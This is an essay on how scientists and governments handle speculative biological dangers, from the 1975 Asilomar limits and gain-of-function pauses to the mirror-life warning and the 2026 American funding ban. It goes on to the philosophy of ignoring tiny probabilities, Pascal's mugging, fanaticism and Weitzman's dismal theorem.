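Biologists have had to decide how to respond to warnings like this before, while informed people still disagreed about the danger. In 1975 they set limits on a new kind of genetic engineering. Since 2012 researchers and governments have repeatedly stopped and restarted work that makes pathogens more dangerous. Scientists have also called for a halt to work towards mirror life before anyone is able to create it.

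### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join genes from different organisms and put the result, known as recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. No such accident had happened, and nobody had good evidence about whether these bacteria could survive outside a laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments until they had discussed the risks.

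That discussion took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, agreed to replace the pause with containment measures that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep a few experiments on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules along these lines in June 1976.

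The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human", though people often hold it up as a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and nobody discussed the people whom the technology might affect. By Campos's account, participants started on guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. Some of the public had a say in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then allowed them with extra safeguards.

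James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against the restrictions. Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that Watson objected to deferring research over "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". He later said he would rather eat the standard laboratory strain containing recombinant DNA than be licked by a neighbour's dog.

Watson was largely right about the strain. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Animal tests were reassuring too. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions. A version of the rules is still in force. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and sets lighter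 requirements for low-risk research.

### What the absence of disaster proves

Nobody has traced an epidemic to the kinds of experiment that NIH released from its rules, although laboratories have since done millions of them. By the rule of three, ten million experiments without a disaster would put the rate below about 3 in 10 million per experiment. That limit still allows up to three disasters in the whole period, which over 40 years is a yearly risk of about 7%. However many experiments there were, 40 years without a disaster cannot by themselves rule out a risk of that size. The stronger reasons for confidence are the tests and the long history of bacteria exchanging genes in nature.

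It is also hard to tell whether the precautions were necessary. The bacteria may have been harmless all along, or containment may have prevented an accident. If containment had been preventing serious trouble, trouble should have become more common once NIH loosened the rules. It didn't, so most of the experiments were probably safe from the start. But NIH kept restrictions on the experiments that worried it most, so this record provides much less evidence about those.

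None of this makes the 1974 pause a mistake, because Berg and his colleagues didn't have the evidence that came out of Falmouth, and the delay was short. Fujiwara and colleagues report that someone at one of the Japanese symposia on mirror life cited the history of genetic modification to warn that regulations are difficult to remove. The warning fits the rules on modified crops in many countries, but NIH began loosening its laboratory rules within three years.

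Starting cautiously and relaxing later would be harder with mirror bacteria. Biologists could test the 1970s strain with little danger because its relatives already lived in the human gut, but they can safely test only the components of a mirror organism.

### Pauses in research on enhanced pathogens

In late 2011 two laboratories, one of them Fouchier's in Rotterdam, were about to publish work on enhanced bird flu viruses. Critics feared that a virus might escape or that somebody might use the papers to do harm. The researchers and their supporters thought the results would help people prepare for a natural pandemic. Neither side had a reliable estimate of the risk or the benefit.

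A US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details of the methods out of two influenza papers. Those details were clear information hazards. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the research, which they extended to about a year. In March, about three months after its request, the board saw revised manuscripts and supported publication, and both papers appeared within months. Officials had also struggled to find a way to give the missing details only to people who needed them.

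The researchers whose work was in dispute declared the 2012 pause themselves and decided when to end it. The US government imposed the funding pause of 2014 to 2017 after accidents at federal laboratories. It covered certain work on influenza and two coronaviruses, though officials exempted some projects. When NIH lifted it, the US health department introduced a review of risky proposals before funding.

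A funding pause doesn't guarantee that the research stops. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. But some of those papers could have come from exempted projects, other funders, or work that researchers had finished before the pause and held back.

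In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy under which scientists who broke the rules, and their institutions, could lose federal money (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The next administration suspended it before it took effect, according to Reason (2025). An executive order in May 2025 then directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, until they had a new policy. Two days later NIH said it would not consider new grants for such work. Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter control for years, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts thought its wording was broad enough to stop useful, low-risk studies.

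The order asked for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months. Agencies meanwhile paused 40 projects, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so the pause was poorly targeted if its aim was to prevent a sudden pandemic.

### The American policy of July 2026

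On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It replaces the American policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and covers all biological agents, not just those on a list. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a single independent review body, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. A footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the banned research.

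The footnote matters because the general rule might not have covered mirror life. For an experiment to count as potentially dangerous, relevant experts must generally expect the bad outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they consider possible but highly unlikely. A reviewer who shared Ellington's view of mirror bacteria could therefore have approved a project, however severe the worst case. By naming mirror organisms, officials avoided having to agree on a probability. But the footnote mentions only their creation, so reviewers would have to apply the general rule to earlier steps.

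The ban also has legal limits. No overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, and federal policy mostly doesn't cover privately funded research. The policy states that stopping all such work would require new legislation. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the same procedures, though failure to do so may count against them if they apply for it later.

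Scientists again complained about the wording. Lipsitch, quoted by 虎嗅网, said that the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how agencies applied it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said that stopping research in some of the banned categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

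Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, although another clause gives departments until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. Fouchier and his critics disagreed about the absolute risk, and nobody has settled that question after 14 years of pauses and new policies.

### Early warnings about mirror life

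Chemists gave the first warning in 1992, in a letter to *Science* after a laboratory had made a mirror protein. According to Smith's *Opening remarks*, slides for the 2025 workshop in Washington, they wrote that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. They asked would-be "synthesizers of life" to think about this in detail before starting. In 2010 an article in *Wired* pointed out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases to limit it.

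Both warnings contained the central idea of the 2024 article, but scientists in the field did not seriously consider them. David Relman told Ornes that the danger seemed almost purely theoretical because a whole mirror microbe was so far beyond what chemists could make. This was a reason to think the hazard was distant, but people took it as a reason not to study the hazard, which is close to the mistake Schelling described.

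In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in northern Virginia choosing ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass recalled. The foundation later awarded about $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

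The participants were experts in making cells, but the most important question about mirror bacteria was how other organisms would respond to them, and no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room. Glass, who works with pathogenic bacteria, thinks he came closest. He also says that chemists and synthetic biologists knew little of each other's progress, so few people could see how close their separate lines of work were to converging.

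### The inquiry of 2022 to 2024

Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks around 2016. One staff member suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried but was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he described the problem to Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong.

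Relman couldn't reassure him, so he went to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. He told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person", and none of them found the flaw he was hoping for. Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then gathered a larger group, including Adamala, one of the scientists with a grant for mirror cells. From late 2023 they worked more formally, asking specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence if anyone built them.

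Some people changed their minds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Then he looked at the steps that come before antibodies and saw that many of them could fail. Glass first thought the threat couldn't be real, but began to feel ill as he went through the arguments with Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy.

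In the second half of 2024 the group wrote its report and briefed officials at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Glass said they had also reached the Chinese government indirectly and were trying not to "blindside anybody". They went public on 12 December 2024. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

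In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, the accepted manuscript of the *Science* article, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to block some of the last components needed for a mirror cell. They proposed no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine, and invited critics to send arguments they had missed.

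### Weak points in the inquiry

Asking specialists to refute an idea is better than asking whether they agree with it, but it works best when they can run a decisive test. Here they could only argue. Suppose specialists would fail to find a fatal flaw 95% of the time if the danger was real, and 50% of the time if it was not. Their failure would then be about twice as likely if the danger was real, and someone who began at 10% should move to about 17%. That is worth knowing, but it is a much smaller change than some of the participants seem to have made. (They were also hearing detailed arguments, which may have justified more.)

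The choice of participants is a larger problem. Relman began with leading experts he knew well, and the group grew through personal contacts. People who remain unconvinced rarely sign a warning, so the list of 38 names can't show how many specialists heard the case and rejected it. There has been more disagreement at wider meetings. Yoshihiro Shimizu, a Japanese biologist who attended several of the later international meetings, still favours going ahead if researchers can guarantee containment, according to Fujiwara and colleagues. The social scientist Koichi Mikami said at a symposium that even conferences with hundreds of participants had not included a wide enough range of people.

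Much of the money came from one philanthropic network. Open Philanthropy funded Esvelt, and its employee Wagstaff helped make the case to Glass. Under its new name, it is also one of the backers of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the discussion. Zadeh connects this to longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. A longtermist funder has reason to look for threats to humanity's survival, even very unlikely ones.

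This explains why somebody examined mirror bacteria when nobody else was funding such work. It doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, and several of the authors gave up research they had wanted to do, which funding doesn't easily explain. The greater worry is that the same network helped choose the question, pay for the inquiry and convene the debate about it, so anything the network overlooked could go unnoticed at every stage. Critics also have interests. Zhu's laboratory has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome, which some of the authors would like to stop.

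Secrecy also had drawbacks. Almost three years passed between the dinner in Washington and publication, and just before the announcement an embargo still prevented people who had heard the case from discussing it. Governments and funders heard the case before outside critics could answer it, and the population models that challenged its ecological claims appeared only in 2026. But there were good reasons to check the argument privately, since a false alarm would have done damage and a true one might have drawn attention to a weapon.

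The group released its full technical report, which gave critics far more to examine than the *Science* article did. This was more open than the advisory board's first response to the bird flu papers, but it also made public more of the reasoning about a dangerous organism.

### Funders, the United Nations and governments

The warning drew less public attention than some had expected. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh it was shocking "when nobody really noticed it". At a large synthetic biology fair in Paris the following October, most of the audience at a panel on mirror life had barely or never heard the term.

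Institutions responded more quickly. In 2025 scientists at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for work leading to a mirror organism. Sloan also supports the Dialogues Fund, so its refusal was not an independent judgment of the evidence.

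*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium. UKRI, the main British public research funder, had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, was disappointed, because he thought it uncontroversial to rule out research that leads directly to mirror life. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to create mirror bacteria, so researchers would give up little by promising not to.

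In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on mirror life. According to a summary by United Nations University, the board distinguishes the low risks of mirror molecules from the extraordinarily high risks of self-replicating mirror life, and calls for a global forum, clear red lines and better monitoring. The board cannot enforce these recommendations. The American funding ban followed in July. As of September, according to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against mirror life research.

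Some scientists doubt that mirror life deserves this much attention. Ellington told Ornes that it was "about position 382" on his list of likely harms to humanity, though he wants more study of it. Alexander Titus, a computational biologist on a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that it distracts from "real, measurable" biological threats. His objection is strongest against large spending. Years of conferences and new oversight would take more away from preparing for influenza than a ban on a project that nobody is pursuing, which would take little.

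### Where to stop

Almost everyone in this debate accepts research on small mirror molecules, and most oppose building a self-sufficient mirror organism. They disagree about the steps in between, especially building a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror proteins for use as drugs.

Adamala sees the mirror ribosome as the natural place to stop, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass said that the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years for a mirror organism would change if somebody made a mirror ribosome. Zhu thinks a fundamental gap would remain between the two, and that a ban would give up a more efficient way of making useful medicines. He asks people to distinguish "mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life".

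Whether to ban mirror ribosomes depends mostly on how much work would remain between making one and creating mirror life, and on how much medicine would lose under a ban. Specialists could estimate the remaining work without building a mirror ribosome, although publishing a detailed estimate would create an information hazard. The loss to medicine depends partly on how well chemists can manage with the slower methods they already use to make many mirror proteins. If little work would remain, as Adamala thinks, and the loss is modest, a ban makes sense. If Zhu is right that much work would remain and the loss would be large, a ban would hold back medicine while delaying mirror life only slightly.

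Some scientists' views fall between alarm and unconcern. Ellington doubts the wider danger, but at the 2025 workshop in Washington he said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, according to the National Academies. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it for manufacturing outside cells if no one ever took the next step. That condition would be hard to enforce once the knowledge had spread.

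Self-interest also affects where researchers want to draw red lines. Fujiwara and colleagues report that in Tokyo, most researchers resisted red lines when they imagined their own work being banned. Participants there mentioned human cloning as a rare case of an international ban that had held, and attributed this to cloning's limited benefits. Supporters of a ban on mirror organisms can make the same argument, since Adamala and colleagues consider the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria small, but it is harder to make for mirror ribosomes.

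### RAND's advice on prevention and communication

RAND published two reports on mirror life on 31 July 2026. In one, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention must come before the first mirror organism exists, because it may be impossible to contain afterwards. They think that watching and adapting would offer little protection, since there are few reliable early signs. A mirror ribosome would seem to be such a sign, but only if the laboratory that made it reported it.

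Kalra and colleagues call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world and hidden work would make rivals suspicious. They want the United States to commit clearly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and to work with China on shared assessments of the risk. The American policy issued 11 days earlier supports that commitment but makes working with China harder. It bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which included China in the 2025 order. Officials could still exchange assessments, but joint laboratory work to narrow the disagreement would need other funding.

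The second report concerns what governments should tell people. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, recommend that governments lead the communication and follow five principles:

- make the information accessible;
- be transparent;
- use analogies carefully;
- tailor messages to each audience;
- anticipate objections, misperceptions and inaccuracies.

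The advice on analogies is easy to justify, because each one conveys only part of the argument. One French researcher told Zadeh that mirror life was "a kind of space invader", which conveys how foreign it would be to an immune system but also suggests an attacker with a purpose. Zadeh, asking what it would eat, compares it to a fish in a desert, which makes it sound doomed. Discussing objections openly should help to supply what the analogies leave out.

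RAND's exercises show how much presentation can matter. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially thought self-regulation might be enough. After her team took them through scenarios of how mirror life might come about, their reaction was "very different", and many judged current rules insufficient. They may have noticed real gaps in the rules, or the detail may have made the scenarios seem more likely than they were. To find out which, RAND could show a second group equally detailed scenarios in which the existing rules worked.

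## Whether a tiny probability may be treated as zero

The "non-trivial likelihood" test in the American policy of July 2026 works as a de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk. The policy doesn't give a number for this threshold. Experiments show that people often round small risks to zero without noticing, and philosophers disagree about whether people should do so deliberately.

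### Thresholds from Buffon to modern regulators

The idea came from a gambling puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay even $100 to play. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating the probability of very unlikely cases as zero.

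In an essay of 1777, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day. The essay appears in English in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca's *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. At that threshold, only the first 13 flips count, and the game is worth about $13.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) lists two other proposed thresholds. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose about one in two quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row. Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times Monton's. Monton thinks that people may choose their own thresholds within reason, but Kosonen doubts that this works in ethics. Gamblers can decide by personal taste what a bet is worth to them, but personal taste can't settle how much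 danger a laboratory may impose on everyone else.

Regulators have a practical reason to want thresholds. Fiksel, in *De Minimis Risk*, explains that American statutes on environmental and technological risks often contain absolute requirements that nobody can realistically meet. One such law forbids colour additives that cause cancer, however weakly. The US Food and Drug Administration tried to approve two dyes with estimated lifetime cancer risks of one in nine million and one in 19 billion, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

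A common proposal is to ignore lifetime risks below one in a million. That may be sensible for one person's exposure to one chemical. But if eight billion people each faced that risk, about 8,000 would die. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, so a probability small enough to ignore for one person may still matter when it applies to the whole world.

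### The case for ignoring small probabilities

Nicholas Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) revived Bernoulli's idea. Smith argues that people may ignore small enough probabilities, and Monton argues that they should. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Smith reasons that every practical activity tolerates small errors. A carpenter who needs a board 10.5 cm wide can use one that is 2 mm wider, and decision-makers should have similar leeway with probabilities. But the carpenter can explain why the extra 2 mm does no harm, perhaps because the same screws still fit. Smith needs a comparable explanation of why ignoring a small probability does no harm, and critics deny that such an explanation exists when the outcome is a catastrophe.

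Monton argues, among other things, that people live only once. A bet with a 0.1% chance of winning $1 million and a 99.9% chance of losing $10 has an expected value of $990.01, slightly more than a guaranteed $990, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose $10. This is a good reason not to rely on long-run averages in a one-off choice, but a weaker reason to ignore a small chance of catastrophe, because people who live only once can't recover from a catastrophe.

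Monton also argues that nobody can assign well-considered probabilities to the immense number of remote possibilities, so we should ignore them all. Rethink Priorities builds on this by distinguishing two kinds of small probability. In a fair lottery with a billion tickets, each ticket has a known chance of one in a billion. A person who gives a stranger's promise a one-in-a-billion chance of being true is only expressing doubt, and may have no evidence that distinguishes that number from zero. Rounding down is easier to defend in the second case because the number is only a guess.

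### How a risk disappears when someone divides it

A threshold can give different answers depending on how finely someone divides the risk. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a disaster has a probability of one in 100,000. The disaster is above the threshold, so it counts. But if an assessor splits it into 100 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in ten million and falls below the threshold. The assessor can then ignore all of them, although the disaster is as likely as before.

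Time can be divided in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at one in 30 over a century. Spread evenly over about 877,000 hours, that is one in 26 million per hour. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, describes this kind of division and calls it "mad" to ignore a high overall risk because of it. People do something similar with everyday risks. The philosopher Martin Smith treats the risk of a fatal car accident as de minimis, which is natural for one trip but not for a lifetime of driving.

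The same problem arises when many laboratories do dangerous work. Suppose each has a one-in-two-million chance per year of causing a disaster, and their risks are independent:

| What the assessor considers | Chance of disaster | With a threshold of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory for a month | 1 in 24 million | Ignored |
| One laboratory for a year | 1 in 2 million | Ignored |
| One laboratory for 20 years | 1 in 100,000 | Counted |
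| 1,000 laboratories for a year | 1 in 2,000 | Counted |
| 1,000 laboratories for 20 years | About 1 in 100 | Counted |

If 1,000 safety committees each consider only their own laboratory for the coming year, they can all correctly follow a rule that treats tiny probabilities as zero, and nobody will deal with the combined 1% risk.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, present a dilemma for the principle that sufficiently small probabilities may be treated as zero. If officials apply a threshold locally, they may ignore a death that is almost certain to happen somewhere. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they must predict which other risks people will face and add them all up, which is too hard for a rule meant to save effort. The second half of the dilemma seems overstated, since a government can add up the risks from the laboratories it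 knows about even if it can't predict every future one. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond to Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. It probably is useful where somebody keeps track of the total risk.

Another objection is that treating tiny probabilities as zero removes the reason to take even free precautions. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are identical except that one could very occasionally cause cancer in children with a rare condition. A rule that sets this risk to zero treats the paints as equally good, but the safer one is obviously better. Defenders can use small probabilities to break ties, but the simplest version of the rule would still favor the riskier paint if it were even slightly cheaper.

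### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to group outcomes of equal value before applying the threshold. This fails if slightly different outcomes have slightly different values, as extinction on a Tuesday and extinction on a Wednesday might. Pruss (2022) illustrates the problem with a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random from −1 up to some huge number. If the maximum is ten million, every prize is less likely than one in a million. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would therefore ignore every prize and see no value in a ticket worth about $5 million on average. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes pooling neighbouring outcomes until each pool is likely enough to count, but someone still has to decide where to divide the pools.

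Tail discounting avoids having to decide how finely to divide outcomes. It ranks them from worst to best, then ignores those at each end, up to a threshold probability. Dividing a disaster into 100 versions makes no difference, because they all stay at the bottom of the ranking. But whether a disaster counts may depend on unrelated dangers. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction from one organism would be ignored unless other hazards raised the total probability of outcomes at least as bad above the threshold.

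Kosonen shows that tail discounting also lets a trader exploit people who use it. Someone who ignores the worst 1% and the best 1% of outcomes would turn down a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1 million. Suppose this person is offered a package with a 98% chance of winning $1 and a 2% chance of having to take the coin toss. The big loss has a probability of 1%, so the person ignores it and prefers this package to the same one with nothing in place of the toss. But if the 2% case came up, they would want to back out of the toss. Foreseeing this, they will pay a fee now to remove the option of backing out, and so pay for something they could have had for free.

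A different repair, from Nicholas Smith and Monton, is to add up the risks of relevantly similar choices and ignore them only if the total is below the threshold. They suggest this in reply to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who argued in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities must end up permitting very high risks for very small rewards. For example, someone might accept a one-in-two-million chance of death for one cent. Five million such choices would earn $50,000 but carry about a 92% chance of death.

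The reply is reasonable for one person, but Kosonen points out that groups have the same problem. In a version Rethink Priorities takes from the philosopher Richard Chappell, an asteroid is approaching and a billion people could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches, although a billion launches would have about a 63% chance of success. They therefore have to consider what they could achieve together.

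Risks can be added up in this way only if they are independent, and the risks from mirror bacteria would be only partly independent. Suppose that, depending on biology nobody yet understands, either every accidental infection with a mirror bacterium would lead to irreversible spread or none would, with a one-in-4,000 chance that every infection would. At an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, one laboratory would have a one-in-two-million risk per year, as in the table. But 1,000 laboratories working for 20 years could raise the total only to one in 4,000, not the one in 100 that addition gives, because the same unknown biology would apply to all of them. A risk of one in 4,000 is still 250 times the one-in-a-million threshold.

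Martin Smith proposes that people may ignore an outcome if it is sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. An outcome is abnormal if its occurrence would need a special explanation. He considers a house with a one-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos, with a one-in-20,000 chance for each of two types. If people may ignore chances below one in 15,000, they may ignore the risk from each type but not the risk from asbestos as a whole. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, so dividing the risk by type makes no difference.

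Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reply in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* that the worst risks can also be the most abnormal, as with extreme levels of the radioactive gas radon. Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* responds to them and outlines possible modifications. Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection is serious for mirror bacteria, because an unprecedented disaster would need a very special explanation even if its probability were 10%.

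### Pascal's mugging

Someone who never ignores a small probability has the opposite problem. In Kosonen's version of a puzzle that illustrates this, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, his expected return is 100 happy days. If he thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, discussed the puzzle online in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2009.

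One answer is that larger promises are less believable. If every tenfold increase in the reward makes the promise at least ten times less likely to be true, raising the offer never helps the stranger. Rethink Priorities agrees that belief should fall as the promise grows, but it is hard to prove that belief must always fall that fast. Another answer is that other remote possibilities are reasons to refuse. A second stranger might offer twice as much to anyone who had refused the first, and Pascal has little basis for comparing the two chances.

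Kosonen also retells a biological version by the philosopher Dylan Balfour. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secretive organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the local brewery is developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, and that Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint of its ale.

The warning about mirror bacteria resembles this puzzle only in the size of the stakes. The stranger offers no evidence, whereas Adamala and colleagues set out separate premises that critics can examine and laboratories can partly test. The puzzle also requires a probability so small that any sensible person would dismiss it, and nobody has shown that the risk from mirror bacteria is anywhere near that low.

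The answer also depends on whether future lives count. A one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction has an expected toll of 0.008 deaths among the eight billion people now alive. If the calculation includes 10¹⁴ future lives, one of the more conservative estimates that Kosonen cites from longtermist work, the expected loss rises to 100 lives. With 10²⁴ future lives, it is a trillion. Tiny probabilities therefore dominate the decision only when the calculation includes an enormous number of future lives, and a person can take a one-in-1,000 risk to people now alive seriously without including them.

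### Three unwelcome choices

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough outcome is better than the certainty of any modest one. This seems absurd in Pascal's mugging, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory that avoids fanaticism has other implausible implications.

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

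The general result is that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Timidity:** by any possible standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff x and two positive probabilities p > q, close together by that standard, such that getting x with probability p is no worse than getting any finite payoff y, however large, with probability q.
- **Recklessness:** for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however tiny, there is a finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure.
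- **Non-transitivity:** there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with a guaranteed payoff x. If timidity is false, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of these trades brings the probability down to any positive p. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so recklessness follows. A similar trilemma applies to harms. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend there, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

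Treating probabilities below a threshold as zero avoids recklessness, but it is timid. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of losing a house counts but a 0.99-in-a-million chance of human extinction does not. A theory that puts an upper limit on value is also timid, and it can make today's choices depend on distant events. If wonderful lives in remote galaxies have already brought the universe near the limit, the theory implies that greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth hardly matters.

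The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 with a related argument. He argued that someone who rejects it may need to know how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley before deciding whether to take a long shot today. They may even have to reject the long shot before doing the research, despite knowing that any discovery about those lives would favour taking it. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind such arguments conflict with fanaticism, while restricted versions support it. Every consistent position that survives his analysis has uncomfortable implications.

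The trilemma is a good reason to distrust any simple rule for all small probabilities. It matters less for choosing a laboratory policy, because it arises only when payoffs can grow without limit and probabilities can shrink towards zero. Most published estimates of biological catastrophe are not in that range.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without any mugger or devil. His dismal theorem shows how uncertainty about rare disasters can make expected loss infinite. In simplified form, it has five steps:

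1. An extra unit of consumption (what people have to live on) is worth more to the poor. Economists often set its value at C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level. If η is 2, a fall in consumption to a tenth makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.
2. Write a fall in consumption as C = e^(−y), so that a larger y means a worse disaster. The value of an extra unit is then e^(ηy), which rises exponentially.
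3. If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, very bad outcomes become improbable faster than their harm rises. The average is finite.
4. In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y.
5. An exponential increase eventually outruns any power-law decrease, so the average
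$$E[C^{-\eta}] = \int e^{\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$
is infinite, where f(y) is the probability density of y.

The theorem implies that society should give up an unlimited amount now to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. When η is greater than 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite for the same reason. For example, suppose η = 2 and y follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which corresponds to very little data. The outcome y = 10 is about 14 times less likely than y = 5, but an extra unit of consumption is about 22,000 times as valuable there. The worse outcome therefore adds about 1,600 times as much to the average value of an extra unit.

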